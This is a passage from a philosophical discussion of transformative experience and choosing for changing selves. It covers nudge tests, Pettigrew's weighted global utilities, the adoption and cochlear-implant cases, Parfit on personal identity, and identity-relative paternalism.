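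The nudge to adopt fails the repaired test in Happy Parent but passes it in Unhappy Parent, where every self ranks parenthood first. We can also use Pettigrew's numbers to test a nudge against adopting. In the table, we assume that she approves of a nudge whenever she prefers the life it leads to, and that she does not object to being nudged.

| Nudge | Approves before? | Approves after? | Passes? | Value she then puts on her life |
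|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent: adopt | No (8 against 12) | Yes (128 against 4) | No | 128 |
| Happy Parent: stay child-free | Yes (12 against 8) | Yes (12 against 8) | Yes | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent: adopt | Yes (128 against 120) | Yes (12 against 8) | Yes | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent: stay child-free | No (120 against 128) | No (120 against 128) | No | 120 |

In both cases the test allows the nudge towards a life she will value at 12 and rejects the nudge towards a life she would value ten times as much.

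A defender of the test has a good answer to Happy Parent. The test is meant to determine when a government may interfere, and a person who doesn't want to adopt can object to being pushed into it, however happy it would make her. This answer doesn't help with Unhappy Parent, where the test permits a government to steer someone towards a bitter disappointment because she will rank the alternative slightly lower. The defender might reply that nobody would want to adopt if she knew how it would turn out. But knowing the outcome needn't change her mind if she regards raising a child as a calling, like the person who thinks marriage is sacred.

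Two yes-or-no answers record only which life she ranks higher at each time. They leave out the gap between 120 and 12, which appears only when we compare the columns of Pettigrew's table. Pettigrew still asks her both before and after the decision, but has her answer with a weighted average of her values at different times, which reverses the verdict on adopting in each case.

Howard suggests asking about both options instead. If a person would reasonably be glad that a proxy took a certain option, and would reasonably have regretted it if the proxy hadn't, the proxy is justified in taking it. Deborah's case doesn't meet this condition, because she wouldn't regret waiting. The condition also explains why Harman should work on her paper, since she would regret the film. But Unhappy Parent meets it too. After adopting she is glad (12 against 8), and if she stayed child-free she would regret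 it (120 against 128). Howard avoids comparing how glad the person would be in each outcome, because the decision shapes the values by which she would judge it. That worry is reasonable, but without comparing the strength of her attitudes between outcomes, the principle doesn't account for how disappointing parenthood would be.

### Forecasting later approval

All these tests assume we know how the person will feel. L. A. Paul argues in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some decisions we can't know this. Friedman quotes her definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience, as a first taste of durian does. It is personally transformative if it changes her point of view enough to revise her core preferences or how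 she experiences being herself. Becoming a parent can be both epistemically and personally transformative.

For a standard decision, a person needs to know how much she would value each outcome. The value of being a parent depends partly on what it is like, and on Paul's view she cannot know that until she is one. She also can't tell how her preferences will change, so she doesn't know what standard she will later use to judge her life. In Happy Parent, she would be sure of only the top row of the table, and even there the 8 would be a guess about a life she can't imagine. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul (2021) extend the point to groups, arguing that such changes limit anyone's ability to make informed, rational and authentic plans.

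The natural response is to ask people who have had the experience. Yuri Cath, in a 2019 paper summarised on PhilArchive, observes that people routinely read books such as *What It Is Like to Go to War*, apparently hoping to learn what an experience is like, which philosophers say testimony cannot teach them. But a forecast may not require that knowledge. If nearly everyone with tastes like mine enjoys a dish, I have good reason to expect to enjoy it, even if I can't imagine the flavour. Howard makes the same point about parents, who can predict what their child will come to value by listening to people who have lived through something similar, without understanding why the child will value it.

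Testimony has limits even as a forecast. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats the report from Paul's book that people either love or despise durian. A newcomer can learn from this to expect a strong reaction, but not which one. The question we ask also matters. The parents in Happy Parent and Unhappy Parent will both say they are glad they had children, and Harman has explained why many others would too. It would be more useful to ask parents how much they value the lives they have, and to ask similar people without children the same question.

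Paul's rejoinder applies even if the forecasts are good. According to the introduction to her interview on the podcast site Preposterous Universe, people who have made the choice can tell us what they think of it, but we can't tell from this whether it is a good choice from the standpoint of our current selves. Suppose the person in Happy Parent learned from a flawless study that she would value parenthood at 128. If she adopted for that reason alone, she would be acting on the values of someone she does not yet recognise as herself, and setting aside what she cares about now. Paul thinks something would be missing from such a decision even if it turned out well. According to Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, living authentically partly means discovering what it is like to make one's own choices and respond to what follows, and even a choice that brings hardship has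 this value.

This is more convincing as an account of what some people want from their decisions than as a reason to ignore evidence. A person can take other people's experience seriously and still make up her own mind, much as she might consult friends before taking a job. But if a competent adult wants to find out for herself, a doctor or a government acting as her proxy would take something from her by making the choice, even if the proxy could predict her later approval perfectly. So a good forecast doesn't by itself justify taking over the decision, though some people are too young to make it at all.

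### Cochlear implants for young children

A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve electrically, which can help a profoundly deaf person perceive speech. Howard reported in 2015 that implants were generally thought to work best if a child received one before age three. If parents waited for the child to decide, the child might therefore lose much of the benefit to spoken language. About nine in ten deaf children had hearing parents, who had no experience of growing up deaf. Medical researchers often measured an implant's success by fluency in speech, while deaf advocates asked whether the child had good access to language of any kind, including sign language. The advocates warned that an early implant could harm a child's overall development if it kept the child from learning to sign.

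Harman imagines parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby, Stevie, an implant. They have deaf friends who value deaf culture and the lives it has given them, and who don't wish they had been cured. The parents predict that without an implant Stevie will grow up to feel the same, and that they will love the person he becomes. Harman accepts that all these attitudes would be reasonable. But they would depend on a character that Stevie hasn't yet developed, so she thinks they give his parents no reason to refuse the implant now. Unlike Deborah's child, Stevie exists whichever option they choose, but the parents would become attached to the particular person that growing up deaf would make him.

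Harman also believes that being deaf is worse for Stevie than being able to hear. Howard doesn't share this belief and points out that many deaf people reject it, but agrees that the parents' argument is bad. The same argument supports giving Stevie the implant just as well, since he would probably be glad of that too and might be unable to identify with the deaf adult he would have been. The before-and-after test doesn't help either, since a baby has no view about implants for his parents to consult. They can consider only his later attitudes, which their choice will do much to form.

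Howard thinks the parents should at least consider Stevie's future attitudes as well as their own. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parental paternalism as a wager that the child will come to recognise its wisdom. Parents make this wager whenever they insist on piano lessons. But predicting that a child will be glad cannot be enough, as Howard shows with a story that the journalist A. J. Liebling told about the Fratellini family of clowns. An elderly Fratellini recalled on French television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. He blessed his father for it and regretted that people now disapproved of such things.

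Howard wants a criticism that even the father would have to take seriously, so it can't assume that an ordinary walk is better than a clown's. The father breaks the boy's legs to narrow his options to one career, so the boy's later gladness might be an adaptive preference, the philosopher Jon Elster's term for a preference that shifts unconsciously to fit what a person can still have. The father can't know in advance whether the gladness will be that or real endorsement. If he leaves the boy's legs alone, the boy will probably be glad of that too, and there will be no such reason to doubt him. The comparison therefore favours leaving the boy's legs alone.

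Howard thinks the comparison is inconclusive in Stevie's case. Stevie's mother can reasonably deny that growing up deaf would narrow his options in the same way, because many of the obstacles deaf people face come from how others treat them. She can then trust his gladness whichever choice she makes. But this answer depends on how much deafness limits a person's life, which is the question that divides Howard from Harman. Someone who thinks deafness closes off much of life will suspect that the gladness of deaf adults is adaptive, while someone who thinks it opens up as much as it closes off will take them at their word. We therefore need a view about that dispute before we know whose gladness to trust, and Howard's method can't settle how good the two upbringings are without one.

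Stevie's mother could still make the wrong choice. Some deaf advocates think an early implant would be a mistake, and Harman thinks it would be a mistake to refuse one, yet all of them can accept that Stevie would reasonably endorse either upbringing. They disagree about other things, such as his welfare and what he would lose. Parents may also have reasons of their own. Howard describes a deaf single mother who concludes that an implant would probably benefit her son most. Medical experts advise raising children with implants in spoken language, but she has cultural and economic reasons to raise him in sign language. His later endorsement could help show that declining the implant is a permissible way to treat him, even if it isn't the best option for him.

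### When the answers do not settle the choice

Sunstein argues that his test is useful even when it doesn't select a single option, because it rules some out. If Gretchen had disliked the salads, her employer's new layout would have failed the test. The test therefore constrains a proxy, but it can also rule out too much. In the marriage case, the person will regret either choice, so a nudge in either direction fails, even one towards the single life that she would like. To predict regret is to predict that she will wish for the alternative, which she could do even if she had the better of the two lives.

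When a person disapproves beforehand, the proxy has to answer to someone who objects now. A government that wants to nudge the person in Happy Parent can't answer her present objection by pointing out that she will later withdraw it. It might still have a good enough reason to go ahead, but that reason would have to take her objection into account. With Mary's insurance plan and Stevie's implant, there is no such earlier objection, so the choice depends more on how well each option would go.

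If a person would endorse her life either way, that is at least a reason to think neither option would leave her with a life she rejects. Paul and Sunstein suggest that one might then use direct measures of welfare to choose between the options, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Sunstein also suggests looking at what well-informed people choose when they have to make an active choice. A designer could find out which insurance plan such people pick when there is no default, and enrol Mary in that one. Stevie's parents can't do the same, because infants cannot make an informed choice and most of the adults they could ask have already been shaped by one upbringing or the other.

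## Weighing the preferences of earlier and later selves

Pettigrew holds that someone making a decision acts for all her selves, past, present and future, much as the leader of an activist collective has to choose for members with different aims. He concludes that she should decide by global utilities. The global utility of a life is a weighted average of the local utilities that her selves in that life assign to it as a whole.

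Only her values need averaging. For beliefs, Pettigrew has her use the probabilities she holds now, as long as they take proper account of her evidence. The members of a collective all want their leader to get the facts right, so they can't complain if she relies on her own best estimate. They can complain if she relies only on her own values. The value of an option $a$ is then:

$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \,\|\, a) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a \,\&\, s)$

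Here $s$ is one way the world might go, including how her utilities would develop. $U_{s,i}$ is the local utility function of her $i$-th self in $s$, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is the weight that self receives. The weights in each $s$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which is harmless as long as every life contains the same number of selves. For each course her life might follow if she chose the option, she takes the weighted average of the utilities her selves in that life assign to it, then multiplies by the probability of that course. She then adds up the results. If her utilities never change, this is ordinary expected utility.

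The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions. The theorem does not apply to Pettigrew's method because it uses the strength of each self's preferences as well as their order. He therefore has to explain how to compare the strength of different selves' preferences.

### The two adoption cases

If the person choosing whether to adopt gives her present self a weight of ¾ and her later self ¼, life as a parent in Happy Parent has a global utility of ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. The child-free life has 12, because both selves rate it at 12. In Unhappy Parent, life as a parent has ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and the child-free life has 120. With these weights, she should adopt in Happy Parent and not in Unhappy Parent, although her present preferences favour the opposite choice in both cases.

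We can also work out how much weight the later self needs to change the decision. If $w$ is the later self's weight and 1 − $w$ the earlier self's, adopting in Happy Parent is worth 8(1 − $w$) + 128$w$, or 8 + 120$w$, which exceeds 12 when $w$ is above 1/30. In Unhappy Parent, adopting is worth 128 − 116$w$, which exceeds 120 only when $w$ is below 2/29.

| | Adopting | Staying child-free | Adopting wins if the later self's weight is |
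|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | 38 | 12 | above 1/30 |
| Unhappy Parent | 99 | 120 | below 2/29 |

To justify refusing in Happy Parent, the person deciding would have to count her present self more than 29 times as heavily as her later self. Counting it three or even ten times as heavily would not be enough. If the later parent rated her life at 1,208 instead of 128, the threshold would rise to 300 times. A strong enough later preference can therefore prevail at any weight above zero.

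Giving stronger preferences more weight seems right when the strength comes from a parent's love for a child. It is much less attractive if a proxy can create that strength, for example by making someone fanatically devoted to a harmless hobby she now finds dull. Giving more weight to her present self would make this harder but not prevent it.

When the numbers are less extreme, the choice can depend on how much weight each self gets. In one illustration, Pettigrew has Aneri rate police work at 3 now and 10 after it has changed her, and conservation work at 5 throughout. (These figures make the police career a much better fit than his description of the case suggests.) Joining the police scores higher only if her later self gets more than 2/7 of the total weight. At ¼, it scores 4.75, just below conservation's 5.

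### What sets the weights

Pettigrew thinks that someone making a decision has a duty to give each of her selves some weight, because she is choosing for a whole person. Morality can cancel this duty. For example, if she now finds eating meat morally intolerable, she may ignore a past self who valued it. She may also owe some selves more weight, such as later selves whom the decision will affect disproportionately, or past selves who made sacrifices for her.

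Within these limits she may favour her present self, much as many people think we may favour our families over strangers. She may give less weight to a later self with whom she expects to have little psychological connectedness. Or she may weight all her selves as equally as possible.

The duty to give each self some weight sets no minimum. A weight of one in a hundred would satisfy the duty and still reverse the verdict on Happy Parent. The moral limit does not help with the manufactured hobby either, because loving a hobby is not abhorrent.

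### Debts to past selves

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago, so he would give the preferences of past selves no weight. To refute him, Pettigrew needs only one case in which it is reasonable to give them some weight.

Brandt himself discussed a case he attributed to Parfit and James Griffin. Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should call one, and many people find that hard to accept. But Pettigrew doubts that Bill's values have changed. He thinks Bill still cares more about integrity than comfort, and that fear is interfering with his acting on it, just as someone can reach for another chocolate while caring more about her health. Brenda, by contrast, is an atheist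 who is converted by seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. It seems fine for her to call a priest, because her values really have changed. A doctor at the bedside would have to work out whether the patient was more like Bill or Brenda.

Pettigrew's own argument begins with the example of Roshni. Her late grandmother worked long hours in manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school, then gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni. Her grandmother wanted her to go to university, but Roshni is almost undecided and leans slightly against it. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let her grandmother's wish decide the matter.

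Pettigrew thinks Blandine's past selves have a similar claim on her. They practised music when they would have liked to see friends, and they worked hard at school so that she could support herself while playing in a band. Without that work she wouldn't have the offer to study physics. Under his Beneficiary Principle, a self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves must give those selves' preferences some weight.

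The two cases differ in that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish, while Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that the younger selves who made the sacrifices never abandoned it either, because they still wanted the music when they ceased to exist. This reply works if Blandine's selves are separate parties who can have claims on one another. If she is one continuous woman who worked towards a goal and then changed her mind, it is harder to see why she can't release herself from the obligation.

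Even if the debt exists, its size is uncertain. Pettigrew thinks both the strength of the obligation and the minimum weight increase with the sacrifice. A student owes more to a benefactor who remortgaged a modest house for her tuition than to a billionaire who barely noticed the cost. If she never sought the benefit, or couldn't refuse it, the obligation is weaker but the minimum weight stays the same.

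He is less sure whether the size of the benefit matters. If two strangers spend an afternoon searching for your lost son and one finds him, you seem to owe them equally. Yet it would be odd if you owed an enormous debt to someone whose enormous effort barely helped you.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind by arguing that nobody may throw a book into your house and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that an obligation can exist even when nobody may enforce it. He also imagines a kidnapper who lets only one member of a group make decisions at a time, with the role passing from person to person. Whoever has the role should consider what the others want, even if they have sacrificed nothing for her. The power to decide passes from one self to the next in much the same way. The analogy supports a general duty to consider other selves better than it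 supports a debt to past selves, since a past self has already had her turn to decide.

### How much the theory settles

Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* argues that Pettigrew's theory gives a struggling decision-maker limited practical help. It uses the case of Fernando, who can bind his retired self to giving part of his pension to charity. In the book, his retired self would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should bind himself, but the formula supports either choice, depending on the weights given to his earlier and later selves, and rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1.

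Pettigrew also argues that Fernando has reason to favour his present values because he is closer to his present self than to his retired one. Burri responds with the case of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity later. The same reasoning implies that she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably argue that her later preference should get more weight because it is morally better. The theory doesn't rule out this argument, or many other considerations that might also affect the weights.

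The formula can still show that no weights would justify a choice. If both selves in the parent's life rated that life between 8 and 10, and both selves in the child-free life rated theirs at 12, no weighting would favour adoption. Burri regards this as useful but secondary, a quality check on decisions reached in other ways. She recommends the book anyway, because she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

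Reviewing Pettigrew's book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, Strohmaier (2021) complains that it dismisses some rival theories too quickly. In one of these theories, people assign utilities to having certain utilities. Strohmaier thinks it deserves more than three pages, especially as the idea returns near the end of the book. The idea matters in one of Pettigrew's own examples. Giang values seriousness and sees no value in frivolity, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and expects that he would if he spent more time with his friend Gail. This preference about his own values seems to be a distinct reason to see her, but the averaging formula has no separate term for it. Giang could include it in his present rating of a life in which he changes, or give more weight to the self he wants to become, but the formula doesn't require him to do either.

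### The revised nudge test

A person who chooses how to weigh the preferences of her earlier and later selves at least lives with the result, whereas a government choosing for her could pick whichever weights supported the policy it wanted. Pettigrew therefore requires a nudger to use the person's own weights. His revised test permits a nudge only if her global utilities favour it both before and after the nudge.

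Suppose she always gives ¾ of the weight to her present self's preferences and ¼ to her other self's. In Happy Parent, adopting scores 38 before the decision and staying child-free scores 12. Afterwards, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 8 = 98 and staying child-free still scores 12. A nudge to adopt passes because adopting scores higher both times. In Unhappy Parent, the nudge fails because adopting scores only 99 before the decision, against 120 for staying child-free. Both verdicts are the opposite of those reached by asking which life each self ranks higher.

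If the weights a person gives to her earlier and later selves' preferences have changed over time, she has to decide which self's weights to use. This seems to repeat the original problem of deciding between those selves' preferences. Pettigrew replies that someone who chooses for a group must give the other members' interests some weight, but need not use the weights they would have chosen in her place. He thinks the same is true of someone choosing for her earlier and later selves.

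The verdict on Happy Parent may seem surprising, since he first thought the nudge was illegitimate. He defends it by arguing that adopting also serves her present ends once she takes her later self into account. But this is true only if she gives that self a weight above 1/30, and the government has to find out whether she does.

Pettigrew suggests estimating how much weight she gives her later selves from what she says, what she has chosen in the past, and what other people say and choose. If people generally give less weight to later selves they don't identify with, and she says she doesn't recognise herself in the parent she would become, she probably gives that parent very little weight. He points out that governments already need such information to justify pension nudges.

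This evidence may be good enough for Aneri, whose break-even weight is 2/7, but it is much less useful in Happy Parent. Someone who says she gives her later self "very low weight" might mean 1/20, which would make the nudge legitimate, or 1/40, which would not.

### When the person has set no weights

Many people have never considered how much weight to give their later selves, so there may be no weights to discover. If a person would settle on particular weights if she thought about it, Pettigrew regards it as acceptable for the government to nudge her towards the choice those weights support, because the government can't then give her ends she would not have given herself.

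The evidence for what the person being nudged would decide will usually be statistical. Pettigrew thinks we can use it without treating her as a product of her age or background. Predicting that almost anyone would choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain doesn't mean denying that they choose freely. A harder worry is that the nudge bypasses the reasons she would have had for reaching the same ends herself. He thinks liberals will disagree about this, but notes that ordinary nudges also lead people to the right choice for the wrong reason.

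In the other situation, the government nudges her without regard to how she would set the weights. Pettigrew imagines that in Happy Parent she would have set them in favour of staying child-free, but the government nudges her into adopting before she has done so. On one influential account, this need not violate her autonomy, because autonomy requires only that she endorse her ends after reflecting on them and on how she got them, and as a parent she might well do that. Pettigrew instead objects to the power that such nudges would give the state, since using them to shape citizens' ends is close to putting party propaganda in schools.

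He tentatively extends the objection to any actor with great power over someone's life. Parents have at least as much power over a young child, who has no weights and no settled way of choosing them. Parents can't avoid shaping the child's ends, so the objection can't fully account for what they may do. When Stevie's parents decide about the cochlear implant, they have to justify the weights themselves.

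The nudger and the person may also disagree about which weights are rational. Suppose she gives her retired self so little weight that she refuses to save a little more. If she does this only because she is misinformed about the arguments, a nudge towards saving can be legitimate, since she would change her mind if she knew them. If she knows the arguments and still disagrees, Pettigrew thinks the government should respect her view. Even if neglecting a later self looks like a moral failing, he doesn't think nudges are the right way to correct moral failings. If the matter is the government's business, the government should legislate, for instance by making pensions compulsory.

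### Putting different selves on one scale

All these calculations need a common scale, on which one self's 8 means the same as another's.

Pettigrew measures a single self's utilities with a standard method based on gambles. We assign arbitrary numbers to the worst and best outcomes, say 0 and 100. If the self thinks another outcome is exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, its utility is 70. Because the endpoints are arbitrary, this method alone doesn't ensure that another self's 0 and 100 represent equally strong attitudes.

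The zero-one rule stipulates that they do, giving every self's worst outcome 0 and her best 1. If the two lives in the adoption tables are the only outcomes, the child-free life in Happy Parent scores 1 throughout, while the parent's life scores 0 at first and 1 later. Adoption can then at best tie, and only if the later self has all the weight. In Unhappy Parent, the parent's life scores 1 throughout and the child-free life scores 0, so adoption wins and the scores don't reflect the parent's disappointment. The rule reverses Pettigrew's verdicts in both cases.

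A longer list of outcomes would not solve the problem. Pettigrew imagines Michael, who keeps thinking up worse tortures. Each new torture becomes the outcome scored 0, which raises the utility of everything else, including a lemon ice cream. Kimmy keeps imagining better worlds, which lowers her other utilities. Their utilities for ordinary things change even though neither of them has come to value those things differently.

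The economist John Harsanyi proposed using empathy instead. Aneri would ask whether she would rather be her present self in one situation or her later self in another, and use such judgements to put both selves' preferences on one scale. These judgements are hardest when a person's values are about to change greatly. Someone without children may be unable to judge whether losing her job now would be better or worse than being a parent whose child loses a job.

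A more promising proposal is to anchor the scale to values that do not change. Aneri might prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla by the same amount before and after joining the police. If two outcomes kept the same value for her, we could use them to align the two scales, as the freezing and boiling points of water align two thermometers. Jacob Ross suggested something similar for comparing moral theories, which may agree about some outcomes but not others.

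But an outcome covers everything she cares about, including her career. "Eating chocolate ice cream" is therefore worth more to her once she loves her job, because she now expects to eat it as a contented police officer. At most, we can say that the difference in value between chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same. That fixes the size of a unit but not the zero point.

Leaving it open matters only because her choice affects which selves exist. Adopting creates a self that would not exist if she stayed child-free. If we subtract 120 from both of the later parent's ratings in Happy Parent, 128 and 4 become 8 and −116. The gap between the two ratings is still 124, but life as a parent now has a global utility of 8, which is lower than the child-free life's 12.

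Pettigrew therefore asks a person to compare how far her rating of one outcome has moved over time with how far apart she rated two outcomes at a single time. In Happy Parent, the prospective parent rated parenthood and a child-free life 4 points apart before adopting. If she could later report that her rating of parenthood had risen by thirty times that gap and her rating of the child-free life had fallen by twice that gap, we could place both new ratings, 128 and 4, on the old scale.

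Nobody could report this so precisely, but rough answers can be enough. With weights of ¾ and ¼, adopting scores higher in Happy Parent if the later parent would rate her life above 24, and staying child-free scores higher in Unhappy Parent if she would rate life as a parent below 96. Timing is the more serious difficulty, because she can compare her old and new feelings only after adopting, and then only if she remembers the old ones accurately. A proxy who has to decide beforehand must rely on people who have already been through the change.

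### How finely to describe the outcomes

Another problem is that the theory's verdict can depend on how much detail we include when we list the outcomes. Pettigrew takes this problem from Matthias Hild's work on combining preferences.

Suppose someone is considering adopting a child who is equally likely to have trait A or trait B. Her present self assigns a value of 2 to adopting, whichever trait the child has. If she adopts, life with the child will change her values, though she will not find out which trait the child has. She will then assign a value of 6 to having a child with the trait hers lacks and −2 to having a child with the trait hers has. Her present self and all her possible later selves assign a value of 1 to not adopting.

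If we describe the outcomes coarsely, as "adopt" and "don't adopt", the later self doesn't know the trait and values adopting at ½ × 6 + ½ × (−2) = 2. Her present self also values it at 2, so with equal weights adopting scores 2, which is higher than 1.

A finer description of the outcomes specifies the child's trait. If the child has trait A, the present self gives that outcome 2 and the later self gives it −2, which averages to 0. The same is true of trait B, so adopting now scores 0 and loses. The coarse description relied on the later self's guess about the child, whereas the fine description includes the link between the child's actual trait and what the later self will value.

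The same problem arises in other examples. Pettigrew shows that whenever extra detail changes an option's score, we can invent an alternative whose value lies between the two scores, so adding the detail reverses the ranking of the two options. The problem disappears if the person deciding is certain how her utilities will develop and will learn nothing new. We have assumed this in the two adoption tables, but it is rarely true of real decisions to adopt.

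He replies that the right level of description includes everything that any of her past, present or possible future selves cares about, and stops where further detail would change nobody's utilities. If all her selves cared only about pleasure and pain, we could specify just those and leave out the number of stars or Mozart's exact height. In the example, the later self cares about the trait, so the fine description is correct and she should not adopt.

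This restores a single answer, but it means rejecting an option that both selves would choose given what they know. Pettigrew can defend that because his general approach combines the reasons behind people's judgements rather than the judgements themselves. The later self favours having adopted only because she does not know which trait her child has.

The practical demand is harder to meet because, to find the right level of description, a proxy has to anticipate everything the person might come to care about, including things that mean nothing to her now. If the proxy leaves one out, the calculation can recommend the wrong option even if every weight is correct.

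## Personal identity and the authority of an earlier self

Pettigrew lets a person give less weight to a later self with whom she has little psychological connectedness. The idea comes from Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's survival consists only in physical and psychological links. Psychological connectedness is the number and strength of the direct links of memory, intention, belief and character between a person at two times. It usually fades as the times grow further apart. A woman of seventy may have few direct links to herself at seventeen, but she has many to herself at sixty-nine, and at sixty-nine she had many to herself at sixty-eight, and so on. Parfit thought that an overlapping chain of this kind can make her the same person at seventy as she was at seventeen.

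A large change of values might end one person's existence and begin another's, so that the earlier self has no more say over what follows than a stranger would. Alternatively, the same person might survive the change but have reason to care less about her distant self than about her present one. Or she might survive it and still be fully bound by her earlier decisions.

Becoming a parent or joining the police doesn't seem to end anyone's existence. A new parent remembers her old life and keeps most of her beliefs. But being the same person doesn't settle which of her decisions should stand, because people are normally free to change their minds.

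### The Russian nobleman

Parfit's best-known example concerns a man who tries to prevent himself from acting on a later change in his values. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr is a nineteenth-century Russian count and a socialist who will inherit large estates. He wants the peasants who farm the land to own it, but he has watched other young socialists lose their ideals. So he signs a document that will give the peasants the land when his father dies, and arranges that only his wife Anna can void it. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to void it, and years later he does ask.

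Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. Someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it, but Parfit thinks Pyotr can't, because the older man is not, in the sense that matters, the man Anna made her promise to. Pettigrew compares the older Pyotr to a son who tries to release his father from a promise made to his mother.

A simpler explanation is that young Pyotr foresaw this request and asked Anna to refuse it, so she would break her promise by letting him cancel it. Our sympathy for the peasants may also affect our judgement. If young Pyotr had instead been a conservative who feared becoming generous, and had made Anna promise to stop him from giving any land away, his values would have changed just as much, but far fewer people would think she should keep her promise. The original example may show that a person can sometimes bind himself against a later change of mind,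 but it gives much weaker support to the idea that a change of values turns him into someone else.

### Caring less about a distant self

Parfit's claim about concern can apply within one person's life. He thought it irrational to care less about a future pleasure merely because it is further away. But a person may rationally care less about it because she has weaker links to the self who will enjoy it, just as she may care more about a friend's pleasure than a stranger's.

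The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that someone who discounts her future in this way can be exploited. As Pettigrew reconstructs the argument, it starts from the premise that some links fade faster than others. A person forgets scratching her nose within minutes but remembers a close friend's news for years. Her connectedness to her future selves therefore drops steeply over the next hour, but hardly at all between a year from now and a year and an hour from now, because by then only the durable links are left.

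Suppose she cares only about chocolate. She values chocolate tomorrow half as much as chocolate today, but values chocolate 366 days away 95 per cent as much as chocolate 365 days away. Today she prefers three blocks on day 366 to two on day 365, because 3 × 0.95 = 2.85. If she still discounts in the same way on day 365, three blocks the next day will be worth only 1.5 to her, so she will prefer the two. She would therefore pay a little now to secure the three blocks, and a little more on day 365 to swap them for the two she could have had for free.

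The example assumes that she discounts in the same way from every date. Ahmed thinks rationality requires this, because the date shouldn't affect how much she cares about her future. Pettigrew answers that some days create stronger links than others. Someone will feel closer to her next-day self on the day her child is born than on a day she will soon forget. But many lives contain long runs of similar days, so this answer protects only some of the people who discount as Parfit suggests.

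Pettigrew's main reply is that a person can be exploitable without being irrational. Suppose that in the morning someone prefers a ticket for *Hamilton* to one for *In the Heights*, and in the afternoon she prefers the reverse. A friend with both tickets could sell her the *Hamilton* ticket in the morning and then charge her to switch in the afternoon. Anyone whose preferences reverse, for whatever reason, can be exploited this way, so Ahmed's argument would imply that ordinary changes of mind are irrational too. She could avoid the loss by preferring *In the Heights* all day. But then, if the morning's choice were final, she would pick the show that her actual morning self likes less. We therefore have no fixed set of preferences by which to show that she would do better overall without the change.

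If this reply works, it removes an objection to favouring the present self, but we still need a reason to do so. Pettigrew finds one in the consequences of giving every self equal weight. Suppose an activist can either make her society less oppressive or train herself to approve of the oppression. Her past, present and future selves would each rate the first life at 5, and would rate the second at 3, 3 and 12 respectively. The averages are 5 and 6, so under equal weights she should train herself to approve. We could exclude selves with abhorrent values, but equal weights would still make it too easy for her to abandon decent values.

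Pettigrew therefore suggests giving a later self less weight the more her values differ from the present ones, counting only values that bear on the decision. If the weight falls fast enough, a later preference could no longer win just by being strong enough. In Happy Parent, the later self adds her weight multiplied by the gap between her rating of life as a parent and the earlier self's rating of 8. If her weight halves whenever that gap doubles, she adds the same amount however strongly she feels. If it falls more slowly, a strong enough preference still wins.

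Unhappy Parent shows a problem with this proposal. The later parent's values are far from the earlier ones there too, because she rates her life at 12 rather than 128. If that distance reduces her weight below 2/29, the averaging formula recommends adopting, and it gives little weight to her disappointment because it is so great.

### Whether a proxy may share the partiality

A person's partiality towards her present self depends on her own links to it, and a doctor or an official has no such links to any of her selves. In *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, Wilkinson (2023) distinguishes prudential reasons, which are reasons of self-interest, from moral ones. A boy who starts smoking may have only a weak prudential reason to avoid an illness fifty years away. But the moral reason not to cause someone a painful illness is just as strong when the victim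 is remote from the person who causes it.

So a proxy working out what would be good for someone shouldn't copy her neglect of her later self. But the proxy can carry out a decision she has made without endorsing that neglect, just as a solicitor can execute a will that favours one nephew without thinking that the others matter less. We can understand Pettigrew's requirement that a government use a person's own weights in the same way, as deference to her authority over her life. We then have to ask how much harm to her later self that authority permits.

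### Treating harm to a later self as harm to another

John Stuart Mill's harm principle permits interference with a competent adult's choices only to prevent harm to others. Parfit thought this drew too sharp a line. He denied that autonomy includes a right to do oneself great harm "for no good reason", and he compared our future selves to future generations, who have no vote. Wilkinson develops the suggestion through three patients, all of whom have the mental capacity to decide when they make their choices:

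- James, who is in his late fifties and has several health problems, refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because he believes it contains a tracking microchip.
- Jenny plans to give birth at home, far from a hospital and without professional help, although her baby's position makes this very dangerous.
- John, in his twenties, made decisions by rolling dice and on that basis registered a refusal of resuscitation. He soon gave up the dice but never reviewed the refusal. At fifty, he collapses at a party.

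We would not let James's mother refuse the vaccine for him on such grounds, or let John's husband roll dice over whether to call an ambulance. Wilkinson proposes identity-relative paternalism, under which we should prevent people from doing to weakly connected future selves what we would be justified in preventing them from doing to others. It gives the strongest reason to intervene in John's case, because decades separate him from the man who rolled the dice. It applies less clearly to Jenny, whom childbirth or the death of her baby might change profoundly. It doesn't apply to James if he soon dies of the disease, because the self who suffers the harm is closely connected to the one who refused.

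Wilkinson would not force a caesarean on Jenny for the sake of her later self, because we would not force a man to give part of his liver to save his brother. He would no longer treat old, unreviewed refusals like John's as binding, but would consider them as doctors consider a family's views. He accepts the odd consequence that his principle can be more permissive about fatal choices than about disabling ones, since a choice that kills someone quickly leaves no distant self to suffer.

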